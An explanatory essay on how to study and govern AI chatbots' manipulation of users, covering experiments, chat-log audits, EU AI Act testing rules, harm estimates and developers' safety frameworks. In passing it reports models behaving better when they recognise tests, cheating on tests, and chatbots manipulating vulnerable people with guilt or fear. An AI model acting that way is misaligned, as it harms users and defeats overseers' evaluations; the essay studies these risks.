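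The figure is also imprecise. If the three groups were of equal size, the margin of error for a simple comparison between two of them would be about 0.085, so the true effect could be zero or as much as 0.12. Adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow this range. Even the upper end is only a third of the effect of the open conversation. But a small shift can matter at scale, because one percentage point among 10 million users is 100,000 people.

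Kalla's summary of the experiment does not describe what participants agreed to or what the researchers told them afterwards. These details affect the ethics of the study, because hiding a chatbot's purpose for eight weeks is a much longer deception than hiding it for ten minutes. They also affect the result, because participants who knew the study was about persuasion might have been on their guard.

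#### Does the result extend to crisis care?

The small effect on policy views is weak evidence about a person in crisis, because she is likely to raise the dangerous subject herself, perhaps every night. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is the hard part of persuasion. That is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform political campaigns, even though he cites an estimate by Chen, Kalla and Le (2025) that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 by traditional methods. The argument is not reassuring about companion apps, because they already have their users' attention.

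People may also rely on a chatbot much more for advice than for political opinions. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. The specialists did not know that, for each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. On the analytical decisions, they chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When later asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

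The agent argued honestly and both options were reasonable, so the specialists may have lost nothing by agreeing. Accepting a colleague's suggestion when two options are close also differs from changing a political opinion. But the experiment shows that hidden influence can be very strong when people have delegated part of a task, and a frightened patient who asks a chatbot what to do has done something similar.

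An attitude scale can miss a change in behaviour. In *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026), some of about 4,000 Americans talked with an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. The assistant generally advised them to cut back on spending. The conversation changed how their inflation expectations affected both their planned and their actual spending, but their understanding of the economy and their explanations of inflation stayed largely the same. A chatbot could likewise talk a woman out of going to a hospital that evening without changing her opinion of hospitals.

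### Changing only what the participant sees

The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit deceived people who had never agreed to take part. *Outer Limits* is a research tool that avoids this by changing a Reddit page only in the browser of someone who has joined a study. It works as follows:

1. The participant installs a browser extension, which assigns her to a version of the experiment.
2. When she opens a chosen Reddit page, the extension replaces the post and its comments, including the authors' names, dates and vote counts. The rest of the page loads from Reddit as usual.
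3. If she votes on the altered post, the extension catches the click before Reddit's own software can react. It changes the vote on her screen and sends a record to the researchers.
4. If she writes a comment, the extension saves it for the researchers and sends nothing to Reddit.

In *Outer Limits*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when online posts have been altered. They showed 219 participants two posts from a humour forum, in original or altered form, and warned half of the participants that the posts might have been altered. Neither the alterations nor the warning significantly changed how unusual the pages seemed. However, the researchers chose their threshold for "no meaningful difference" after the fact, and at half a standard deviation it was generous.

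The result with the warning is useful for consent, because researchers may be able to tell people that they will see altered content without making the page look fake. But a warning could still weaken the content's influence. The result doesn't rule this out, because the humour posts were not trying to persuade anyone, and in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who read a chatbot's instructions were much less persuaded by it.

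The extension can also add an AI system to the page. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, used it to show 270 American Reddit users an assistant that offered either one function or three, such as summarising a post and checking its facts. The three-function version seemed more versatile but did not reliably seem more intelligent or trustworthy. The researchers had prepared the assistant's output in advance, so participants did not have a conversation with it.

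The Zurich team could have used this tool to test, without deceiving any forum members, whether an AI's invented life story makes its arguments more convincing. Each participant would have agreed to join a study, seen a comment from a supposed abuse survivor on what looked like the real forum, and learned the truth an hour later. Mao and colleagues state that keeping the experiment off Reddit does not settle the questions of deception, consent and debriefing. A false story about abuse could still upset a participant.

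The protection also makes the study less realistic. The participant knows researchers are recording what she does, and nobody on the forum can answer her comment or think less of her for it. In another method, researchers keep real posts and change only the order in which a consenting user sees them. Her votes and replies reach real people, but the researchers cannot choose the wording of what she reads.

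### Conversations that have already happened

Studying existing conversations does not expose anyone to additional manipulation. Companies have the most conversations to study, and they can analyse them without having staff read every transcript. Typically, a language model sorts or summarises each conversation, other software groups the results, and researchers see only totals and general descriptions.

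In its 2026 study of disempowerment, Anthropic applied this approach to about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for those that could seriously distort what a user believed, valued or did. This category overlaps with manipulation but is broader, because a chatbot can distort a user's beliefs by agreeing with them. Severe cases made up fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations and were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Users tended to rate the potentially harmful conversations more favourably than others, so a company that relies on complaints or ratings could miss the problem.

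Such a study observes real users and can find patterns that nobody thought to test for. But it does not randomly assign anyone, so causes are hard to establish. Suppose 1,000 customers talk to the supplement chatbot, and 200 of them arrive frightened. The chatbot uses appeals to fear with half of the frightened customers and a tenth of the calm ones. Frightened customers buy the supplement 40% of the time and calm customers 10% of the time, whatever the chatbot writes. In the records, 27% of customers who received an appeal to fear bought the supplement, compared with 14% of the others, so the appeals appear to double the purchase rate even though they had no effect.

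Researchers could correct this by comparing frightened customers only with each other, if they knew who was frightened at the start. They could judge that from each customer's first message, before the chatbot had replied. But people do not always admit to fear, and any hidden difference between the groups would still distort the comparison.

Chat logs also don't show what the user does after the conversation. The company can see that the man with insomnia bought a subscription, but not whether he later saw a cardiologist. It could ask him in a follow-up survey or, with his permission, link his conversations to medical records. Both depend on his cooperation, and people who have been seriously harmed are probably the least likely to answer.

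#### Access through users

Outsiders usually depend on the company for its logs. In CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*, Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, calls researchers' similar reliance on social media companies "problematic". A company can choose which conversations to analyse, how to define harm and whether to publish, and even an honest company may define manipulation in a way that excludes its own sales methods.

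Users can get around this by giving researchers their own chat histories. These donors have consented, and researchers can ask them what happened next. But people who donate may differ from those who don't, and someone ashamed of what a chatbot talked him into probably won't share that conversation. Transcripts can also contain private details about relatives who never agreed to share them.

Users can also let researchers run tests through their accounts. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) describes a Princeton audit in five American states with close Senate races. Participants installed a browser extension that used their own accounts to send ChatGPT the same political questions, twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off.

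Before the 2026 midterm elections, ChatGPT explicitly recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about whom to vote for. About a week after the vote, when participants asked whom they *should have* voted for, it named one in 34 of 616 answers. The Princeton researchers cannot tell whether the date or the past tense caused the change, and they call their analysis preliminary. Naming the candidate who best matches a voter's stated priorities is not manipulation. But the change shows that a safeguard can weaken from one week to the next, so a single audit is a poor guide to a product's later behavior.

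Turning memory on changed the political slant of ChatGPT's answers by 0.16 standard deviations more than repeating the same question did. The answers seemed to move slightly towards the user's own party, though that could be due to chance. A tester who opens a new account would miss any such effect, because a new account has no history. The participants sent prepared questions, so the audit measured ChatGPT's answers but not how people react to them.

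#### Incident reports

An incident report starts with a harm, such as a death, a financial loss or a complaint, and works back to the conversation. It is therefore the most direct evidence that a product can be involved in serious harm, which no experiment may deliberately cause. Developers also often learn from these reports about failures they had not imagined.

Reports cannot show how common a harm is. If a company receives 40 reports about a product with a million users, there may have been 40 cases or 4,000. Victims of manipulation may not know that it happened, and those who do may be too embarrassed to report it. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist, made the same point about targets of foreign influence campaigns in an interview with CNA. A burst of news coverage can also increase the number of reports even if the product hasn't changed.

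#### Acting on what the records show

A researcher who reads old conversations may discover that someone is in danger now. She cannot help if she has removed all names and contact details to protect privacy, but if she has kept a way to identify people, a leak would expose everyone in the study.

A reasonable compromise is for the company to keep the key that links text to users and for researchers to see only anonymous text. They would agree beforehand on what counts as an emergency and who would contact the user. Warnings need to be quick, because one about a suicidal message is of little use six months later. Researchers don't need names to tell the company that its product is harming people in general, or to tell a regulator if the company does nothing. A contract that gives them data but forbids such reports would leave them aware of harm they could not report.

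### Campaign texts in the 2026 midterms

Political campaigns have created another large record of real use. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a partner at Vector Political, a Democratic firm, reports that the firm sent more than 3 million AI texts during the 2026 midterm campaign, which led to over 35,000 conversations. In a congressional race in West Virginia, about 400 of 23,000 texts (1.7%) started a conversation. Of the people who reply to Vector's chatbots, 10–20% stay in the conversation for at least an hour. Most states do not require campaigns to tell voters they are texting with an AI, although some campaigns do tell them.

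Campaigns can receive full transcripts of chatbot conversations with real voters, which a researcher could use to count manipulative tactics. One woman told a chatbot about her parents' racism and wrote that she had never shared this with anyone. She knew she was talking to a "digital assistant", but she may not have known that the firm's partner was watching the exchange live. Researchers who want such transcripts should ask permission from the voters as well as the campaign.

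Researchers could learn little about persuasion from the transcripts. One supplier's software scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign), but a high score may only mean that supporters are more willing to chat. The campaign could instead text a random half of its list and survey everyone later, but few people reply to the texts, so the average effect would be tiny. If half of voters support the candidate, 1.7% of those texted reply, and a conversation wins over 5 in every 100 people who have one, the average effect would be less than a tenth of a percentage point. Detecting an effect that small would take more than 5 million people in each group.

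Randomising people after they reply works much better. Half would have the usual conversation, and the other half would have a neutral one about when and where to vote. The expected difference would then be 5 percentage points, and about 1,600 people in each group would be enough. The experiment is acceptable only if the campaign uses honest arguments, because the objections to misleading voters apply equally to people who answer a text.

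Election results can't replace such a study. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong effects in experiments have not carried over to the real world. The midterms can't confirm this. According to CNA, mostly Republican sponsors spent over $187 million promoting close to 300 AI-generated advertisements, and the Democrats won a landslide. But nobody knows what the result would have been without the advertisements, and a shift of one percentage point would be impossible to separate from everything else that moves an election. Tadepalli is right that there is no sign of a huge effect, but smaller effects could have gone undetected.

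### Live testing under EU law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article also covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so a team planning a live test should check the current wording.

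This ban should not cover an experiment with an invented supplement and a £1 bonus, because significant harm is unlikely. It could well cover frightening real heart patients into buying a real supplement, and the article makes no general exception for people who consent.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. The exemption therefore covers offline tests and tests with simulated users, but not supervised use by customers. Silent running, in which the system processes real messages without affecting anybody, is harder to classify. Article 2(6) separately exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. This may cover a university's purpose-built chatbot, although data protection law and research ethics rules still apply to it.

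Article 60 sets conditions for live tests of systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes systems intended to influence how people vote. The main ones are:

- the developer must submit a plan to the national authority and get its approval;
- the test may last up to six months, with one possible extension of six more;
- qualified people must oversee it, and vulnerable participants need appropriate protection;
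- participants can leave at any time and have their personal data deleted;
- it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions;
- the developer must report serious incidents and then fix the problem, or suspend or end the test.

Article 61 requires informed consent before the test starts. Testers must tell participants about the test's nature and objectives, how long it will last, what inconvenience it may cause and how to withdraw. This is difficult to combine with authorised deception. A company that wants to know whether its voting chatbot steers people would have to tell participants the aim of the test, and a vague phrase such as "how people use chatbots" would probably not be enough. The Act lets testers proceed without consent if asking for it would prevent the test, but only in law enforcement.

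The requirement that people can reverse or disregard an output also suits some systems better than others. A bank can ignore a credit score from a test system, but a voter cannot disregard an argument that has already changed her mind.

A supplement chatbot or a companion app sold as entertainment is probably not on the high-risk list. The ban in Article 5, consumer law and data protection law would still apply, but its maker would not need an approved testing plan or the consent that Article 61 describes. The Act's detailed safeguards for live testing could therefore cover people who try out a voting chatbot but not people who confide in a companion app during a crisis.

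## Deciding on deployment without the decisive test

A company has to decide whether to release its chatbot even though no one is allowed to run the experiment that would measure how many people it seriously harms. The company can still estimate that number by breaking the path to harm into steps and using the best available evidence for each.

### Estimating serious harm in four steps

Manipulation seriously harms someone only if four things happen. There must be an *opportunity*, a conversation in which the system has something to gain from manipulation and the user has something serious to lose. The system must make an *attempt*. The attempt must be a *success*, meaning the user believes or does something she would not have after an honest reply. That change must then have a *serious consequence*, such as a death or the loss of a home.

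The expected number of serious harms is the number of conversations multiplied by four rates, each a share of the previous step. The figures in this table are invented.

| Step | Assumed rate | Number | Best available evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | | 1,000,000 | The company's own count |
| Opportunities | 2% of conversations | 20,000 | Records of real use |
| Attempts | 1% of opportunities | 200 | Simulated users, silent running |
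| Successes | 5% of attempts | 10 | Mock-stakes experiments |
| Serious consequences | 10% of successes | 1 | Incident reports, medical records |

An estimate of one case in a million conversations can be less reassuring than it looks, because errors in the underlying rates multiply. If attempts are ten times as common as the tests suggested and succeed ten times as often, the expected number is 100. If both rates could just as easily be ten times lower, the expected number could be anywhere from 0.01 to 100. A company that publishes only the middle figure hides how wide that range is.

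Opportunities are the easiest step to count once a product is in use. Before release, the company has to estimate their rate from a similar product. The rate also depends on business decisions. If the company gives its chatbot a sales goal for every question about sleep, the number of opportunities can jump even if the model hasn't changed.

A model's attempts to persuade are easy to test for, but their rate depends heavily on the subject and the model version. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that in August 2025 tests, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models tried to persuade users of controversial or conspiratorial claims almost every time. They did so less often on plainly harmful topics. Later GPT and Claude models improved on this test, while Gemini got worse, so last year's attempt rate is a poor guide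 to this year's. The test covers persuasion on request, so it does not measure how often a model manipulates people unprompted.

A company cannot infer how often an AI model's manipulation succeeds from how often the model attempts it, because the number of manipulative cues does not consistently predict their effect. To measure success, the company needs experiments with real people, and those are mostly limited to invented products and small sums of money.

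No permitted experiment measures the last rate well, because serious harm cannot be an endpoint, so the 10% in the table is a guess. Researchers can sometimes improve on such a guess by combining two kinds of evidence. If an experiment shows that a chatbot makes people put off a doctor's appointment by a week, cardiologists can estimate how a week's delay affects someone with a heart condition. Nobody can yet make a similar estimate for a person in crisis whom a chatbot has made to feel guilty.

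A company that doesn't know how often successful manipulation causes serious harm can also assume the worst, which is that it always does. Ten successes can cause at most ten serious harms. If the company would accept ten, or would not accept even one, its decision does not depend on the missing rate. If it would release the product at one serious harm but not at ten, it is guessing at the rate and should say so.

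### Why the steps cannot be treated as independent

The multiplication is correct only if each rate is measured among people who reached the previous step. In practice, the attempt rate might come from simulated users, the success rate from crowd workers and the rate of serious consequences from hospital patients. Multiplying these averages assumes that the people the chatbot most often attempts to manipulate are no easier to influence or harm than anyone else.

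Suppose that, in the same example, one in ten opportunities involves a person in crisis. For these people, each of the last three rates is 5.5 times the average, and for everyone else it is half the average. The averages across all 20,000 opportunities are still exactly 1%, 5% and 10%, so an estimate based on them would still be one serious harm. But the expected number is now about 17, and nearly all of these harms happen to people in crisis.

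The attempt rate may instead be lowest for the most fragile people, because developers train models to be careful when a user mentions suicide. If the rate were a tenth of the average for people in crisis and slightly above average for everyone else, the same calculation would give about half a case.

With repeated use, one conversation can also affect the risk in the next. If a companion app talks someone out of calling a friend on Monday, she is a little lonelier by Tuesday, which gives the app another opportunity to manipulate her and perhaps a better chance of succeeding. A count that treats conversations as independent will miss this. A rough figure for people in crisis is more useful than a precise one for everybody, so the best remedy is to estimate the rates separately for the groups most likely to differ and add up the results.

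### Which way each method is likely to be wrong

A test's error matters less if its direction is known. If a test can only overstate the harm, the actual harm is no greater than the result, so a low result is reassuring. The table lists the likely direction of error for each method when its results are applied to ordinary customers of a finished product.

| Method | Step it informs | Likely error | Reason |
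|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users told to provoke failures | Attempts | Too high | Most customers are not trying to make the chatbot misbehave |
| Simulated users meant to be typical | Attempts | **Unknown** | Synthetic dialogues contained more manipulative cues than real ones in one study, but exposed fewer faults in another |
| Any test that the model recognises | Attempts | Too low | The model may behave better when it knows it is being tested |
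| Tests with the developer's filter off | Attempts that reach users | Too high | The filter would stop some of them |
| Silent running | Attempts | Probably too low | Reviewers see single replies and miss what builds up over a conversation |
| Mock-stakes experiments | Successes | **Unknown** | People take more care with real savings, but real danger also frightens them more |
| Experiments with a specific warning | Successes | Probably too low | Customers get no such warning |
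| Studies that screen out vulnerable people | Successes and serious consequences | Probably too low | The people most at risk are missing |
| Supervised use | Serious consequences | Too low | Staff step in before the harm occurs |
| Chat records | Opportunities | **Unknown** | People hide their fears, but software also flags harmless conversations |
| Incident reports, used to count cases | Serious consequences | Too low | Many victims never report |
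| Incident reports, used to estimate the share of successes that end badly | Serious consequences | Too high | Nobody reports a successful manipulation that did no damage |

Several of these errors can occur in the same study. A simulated user who provokes failures raises the measured attempt rate, and a model that recognises the simulation lowers it, so the direction of the combined error is unknown even though the table gives a direction for each. The two unknowns about people's behaviour are also hard to remove with larger samples. A mock-stakes experiment with 100,000 participants would give a very precise estimate of how people behave when £1 is at stake, which may differ from how they behave when the stakes are high.

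### Three positions on missing evidence

People who accept all of this can still disagree about what to do, most sharply when delay also leads to deaths. Suppose a charity runs a text line for people in crisis. Every year, 20,000 people who write at night give up before a counsellor is free, and 20 of them die or seriously injure themselves that night. A company offers the charity a chatbot that would talk to people while they wait and would be instructed to keep them in the conversation until a counsellor arrives.

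The charity believes that company during the wait would prevent five of the 20 cases. But the instruction gives the chatbot a reason to manipulate, for example by telling someone who wants to leave that it will blame itself if anything happens. Everyone who writes is in danger, so all 20,000 conversations are opportunities to manipulate. With the same invented rates as before, there would be 200 attempts, ten successes and one serious harm, so the chatbot would prevent a net four cases a year. If any one of the true rates is ten times higher, it would cause five more cases than it prevents.

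#### Withhold it until someone shows that it is safe

The best argument for waiting is that a company allowed to release any product not proven harmful benefits from not looking for harm. If the company must prove safety first, missing evidence holds up the release, and the company has the resources to gather that evidence. This requirement also protects the people who write to the line, who are in no condition to judge the chatbot themselves and cannot undo any harm it does.

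The charity may never get this proof. It could randomly assign people to the chatbot or the ordinary queue, provided that it did not know which was better and kept its usual emergency care for both groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20 deaths or serious injuries per 20,000 people to 16, it would need about 350,000 people in each group. Reaching that total would take 35 years of this line's unanswered callers, and the model would be obsolete within one or two years. If the charity's beliefs are right, the group in the ordinary queue would also have about 70 more deaths or serious injuries than the chatbot group.

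Supporters of waiting can reply that they never asked for a count of deaths. They could accept obtainable evidence, such as several thousand clean conversations with realistic simulated callers, followed by a supervised period with a counsellor reading along. This standard is sensible, but meeting it would show only that the chatbot rarely attempts manipulation. The last two rates would be as uncertain as before, so supporters could not claim to have shown that the chatbot is safe.

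#### Deploy it with limits and monitoring

On this view, refusing to deploy the chatbot also harms people, and the charity should compare the chatbot with what people get now, which is no reply. In the meantime, the charity can limit the risk by having the chatbot give the emergency number in its first message, letting a counsellor take over any conversation, and deciding beforehand what would make it switch the system off.

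Monitoring can detect manipulation attempts much more reliably than it can detect the deaths they might cause. If 1% of conversations contain an attempt, a reviewer who reads 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. One extra death a year would be too small a change to detect, because chance alone moves a yearly total of 20 up or down by four or five. The charity should therefore base its decision to switch off the chatbot on the rate of attempts and not wait for a rise in deaths.

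The estimated benefit is the weak point in the case for deployment, because the five prevented cases are as much a guess as the one caused, and the figure may well come from the company selling the chatbot. Comparing the chatbot with no answer at all can also become outdated. Once the chatbot is running, the charity may cut its night staff, and switching the system off would then leave people worse off than before it was introduced. A commitment to withdraw the chatbot does little to protect people without a funded replacement, so the charity should keep funding the counsellors' posts for as long as the trial lasts.

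The case for early release depends on how much harm waiting would do, and any seller can also claim urgency. The supplement company might say that its customers need better sleep now, but a delay would do them very little harm, because they can read a leaflet or see a doctor.

#### Forbid the manipulative design

A third group would ban manipulative designs regardless of their measured effects. They argue that telling a suicidal person that a machine will blame itself if she leaves wrongs her whether or not she stays. The ban would cover making users feel guilty for leaving, claiming invented feelings, and rewarding longer conversations in training. A regulator could enforce it by reading the chatbot's instructions and training records, without counting how many people were harmed. The charity would lose little, because its chatbot could still ask the person to stay and honestly say that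 a counsellor will be free in about 12 minutes.

One objection to the ban is that it might lead to deaths. If guilt kept more people talking than an honest request did, some of them might survive because of it. This is possible, but those who want an exception would have to show that guilt saves lives, which would require running the experiment that research ethics forbids. Meanwhile, any company that wanted to keep its users online could claim the same exception.

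A more serious objection is that a ban on manipulative design does not cover everything a model does. The company's instruction only tells the chatbot to keep people in the conversation, but the model might start using guilt on its own in one conversation out of 100. Somebody still has to measure that rate and decide what rate is acceptable. Manipulation is also sometimes hard to distinguish from acceptable pressure, since a good counsellor will sometimes press a person quite hard to stay on the phone.

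The EU's ban on manipulative AI only partly follows this approach, because its harm test, which Akbulut and colleagues summarise, means a regulator must still consider consequences.

For the text line, the ban and the limits work better together than either does alone. The charity can refuse any version with a manipulative design or a reward for longer conversations without needing data. It can then use the attempt rate to decide whether to run the remaining version. Withholding the system is the right default for a product like the supplement chatbot, whose users lose almost nothing by waiting.

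### What Google accepts as evidence

The largest developers have written rules for some of these decisions. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) sets *critical capability levels*, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if Google added no protections. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls this level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

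The level covers the success and consequences of manipulation. It leaves out the model's own tendency to attempt it, because the framework treats manipulation as misuse, in which a person with bad intentions directs the model. The model's restraint is considered only afterwards, as one of the protections, when Google can count a high refusal rate as evidence that such a person would fail.

Google tests each new frontier model before its first release and sets an *alert threshold* below the critical level to give itself some warning. To judge whether a model has reached the critical level, Google can use test results, expert opinion and other information. If the model has not reached it, Google considers the risk acceptable. If it has, Google needs two things before deployment: a *safety case*, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is low enough, and approval from an internal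 governance body.

Much of the evidence on manipulation comes from the experiments with invented funds and supplements, which King describes as the foundation for how Google tests its models. Those experiments cannot show that severe harm would follow, so that judgement has to rest on other grounds. Google admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

Under the framework, Google also tracks a lower level of capability, at which harm could be significant but not severe, for biological and similar weapons and for models that evade human control. It has no such level for manipulation. This would matter to the charity because a model that caused a few deaths a year on text lines would probably never reach the critical level, and Google would have to deal with it under its other safety policies.

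Google may also consider what rival models can do. If another public model is just as capable and has weaker protections, releasing one more adds little risk. This is a fair description of a single release, but if every company reasons this way, the weakest protections on the market become the standard for all of them. OpenAI has a similar provision. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a "critical" risk if a competitor had already released a comparable one.

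The published result for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced in September 2026, contains little on this subject. According to the summary that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out that the model was approaching its thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and stealth. The summary does not list harmful manipulation, which suggests that Google did not see Argon as close to that threshold, but it does not give the margin or show how much the conclusion depended on an invented supplement. Mowshowitz also notes that Argon recognises tests much more often, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results.

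Google has since announced newer models, including Gemini 4 Carbon. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) gives figures for security flaws, cheating on tests and unsupported claims, but none for manipulation.

### OpenAI's reliance on monitoring

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for its models' most dangerous capabilities, included persuasion. A model reached the "critical" level if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped the category and tracks three others, including biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI reasoned that the risks of persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. It planned to handle them instead through its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and by watching for violations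 after release.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepts that persuasion partly needs a response from society, but argues that OpenAI should still track it. He is right that tracking is compatible with a wider response. Society could plan that response more easily if developers published what their models could do.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under European and Californian law, covers harmful manipulation again. It divides most other risks into tiers of increasing danger and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, but it does not yet have working tiers or such an estimate for manipulation. OpenAI says that it is at an early stage and that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing before release.

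This argument is reasonable for influence operations, because a campaign run through 500 accounts is visible in the pattern of use, and a test of single conversations would miss it. It is much weaker for a person talking alone with a chatbot, because no pattern links her to anyone else and the manipulation may come from the product itself. The framework's example of severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, also fits a campaign or an attack better than it fits deaths that happen one at a time.

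The treatment of missing evidence differs sharply between risks. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a risk threshold merely because it could not rule this out. It did so for its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not exclude critical hacking abilities, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The same uncertainty about manipulation has no such effect, because there is no manipulation threshold.

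Testing before release is evidently possible. Google does it, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities the company assessed, along with weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI could set a provisional tier, as Google has, and revise it as the evidence improves.

### The duty to assess manipulation in the EU

European law gives developers less choice about whether to look for risks. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet them. The Code's chairs and vice-chairs describe it as voluntary, so a company may comply with the Act by other means.

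A company that signs must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks. For each, the company must gauge likelihood and severity and decide whether the level of risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company must add protections and repeat the process.

The Code defines harmful manipulation mainly as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among powerful decision-makers. Companies can test for it with benchmarks, adversarial testing, simulations or studies with human participants, and they do not have to run experiments on people in danger, which no ethics board could approve. However, two companies can comply with evidence of very different quality, since one might run nine experiments with 10,000 people and another a set of simulated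 conversations.

OpenAI's framework is meant to summarise how the company follows the Code, but it doesn't estimate the probability and severity of harm from manipulation, as it does for the other three risks. This is hard to reconcile with a duty to estimate both for all four risks. Monitoring after release can eventually provide the missing estimate, but only with data from the first users, who will already have been exposed to the risk.

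These duties apply to the developers of the most advanced models. The Code does not require a charity that puts such a model on its text line to estimate anything, and the developer's assessment did not cover the 20,000 people waiting for a counsellor. Before signing a contract, the charity could ask the developer for the attempt rate in simulated conversations with people in crisis, using the same instructions its own chatbot would receive. If the developer has no such figure, the charity can run the test itself if it pays for the computing and sets aside a few weeks of its counsellors' time.
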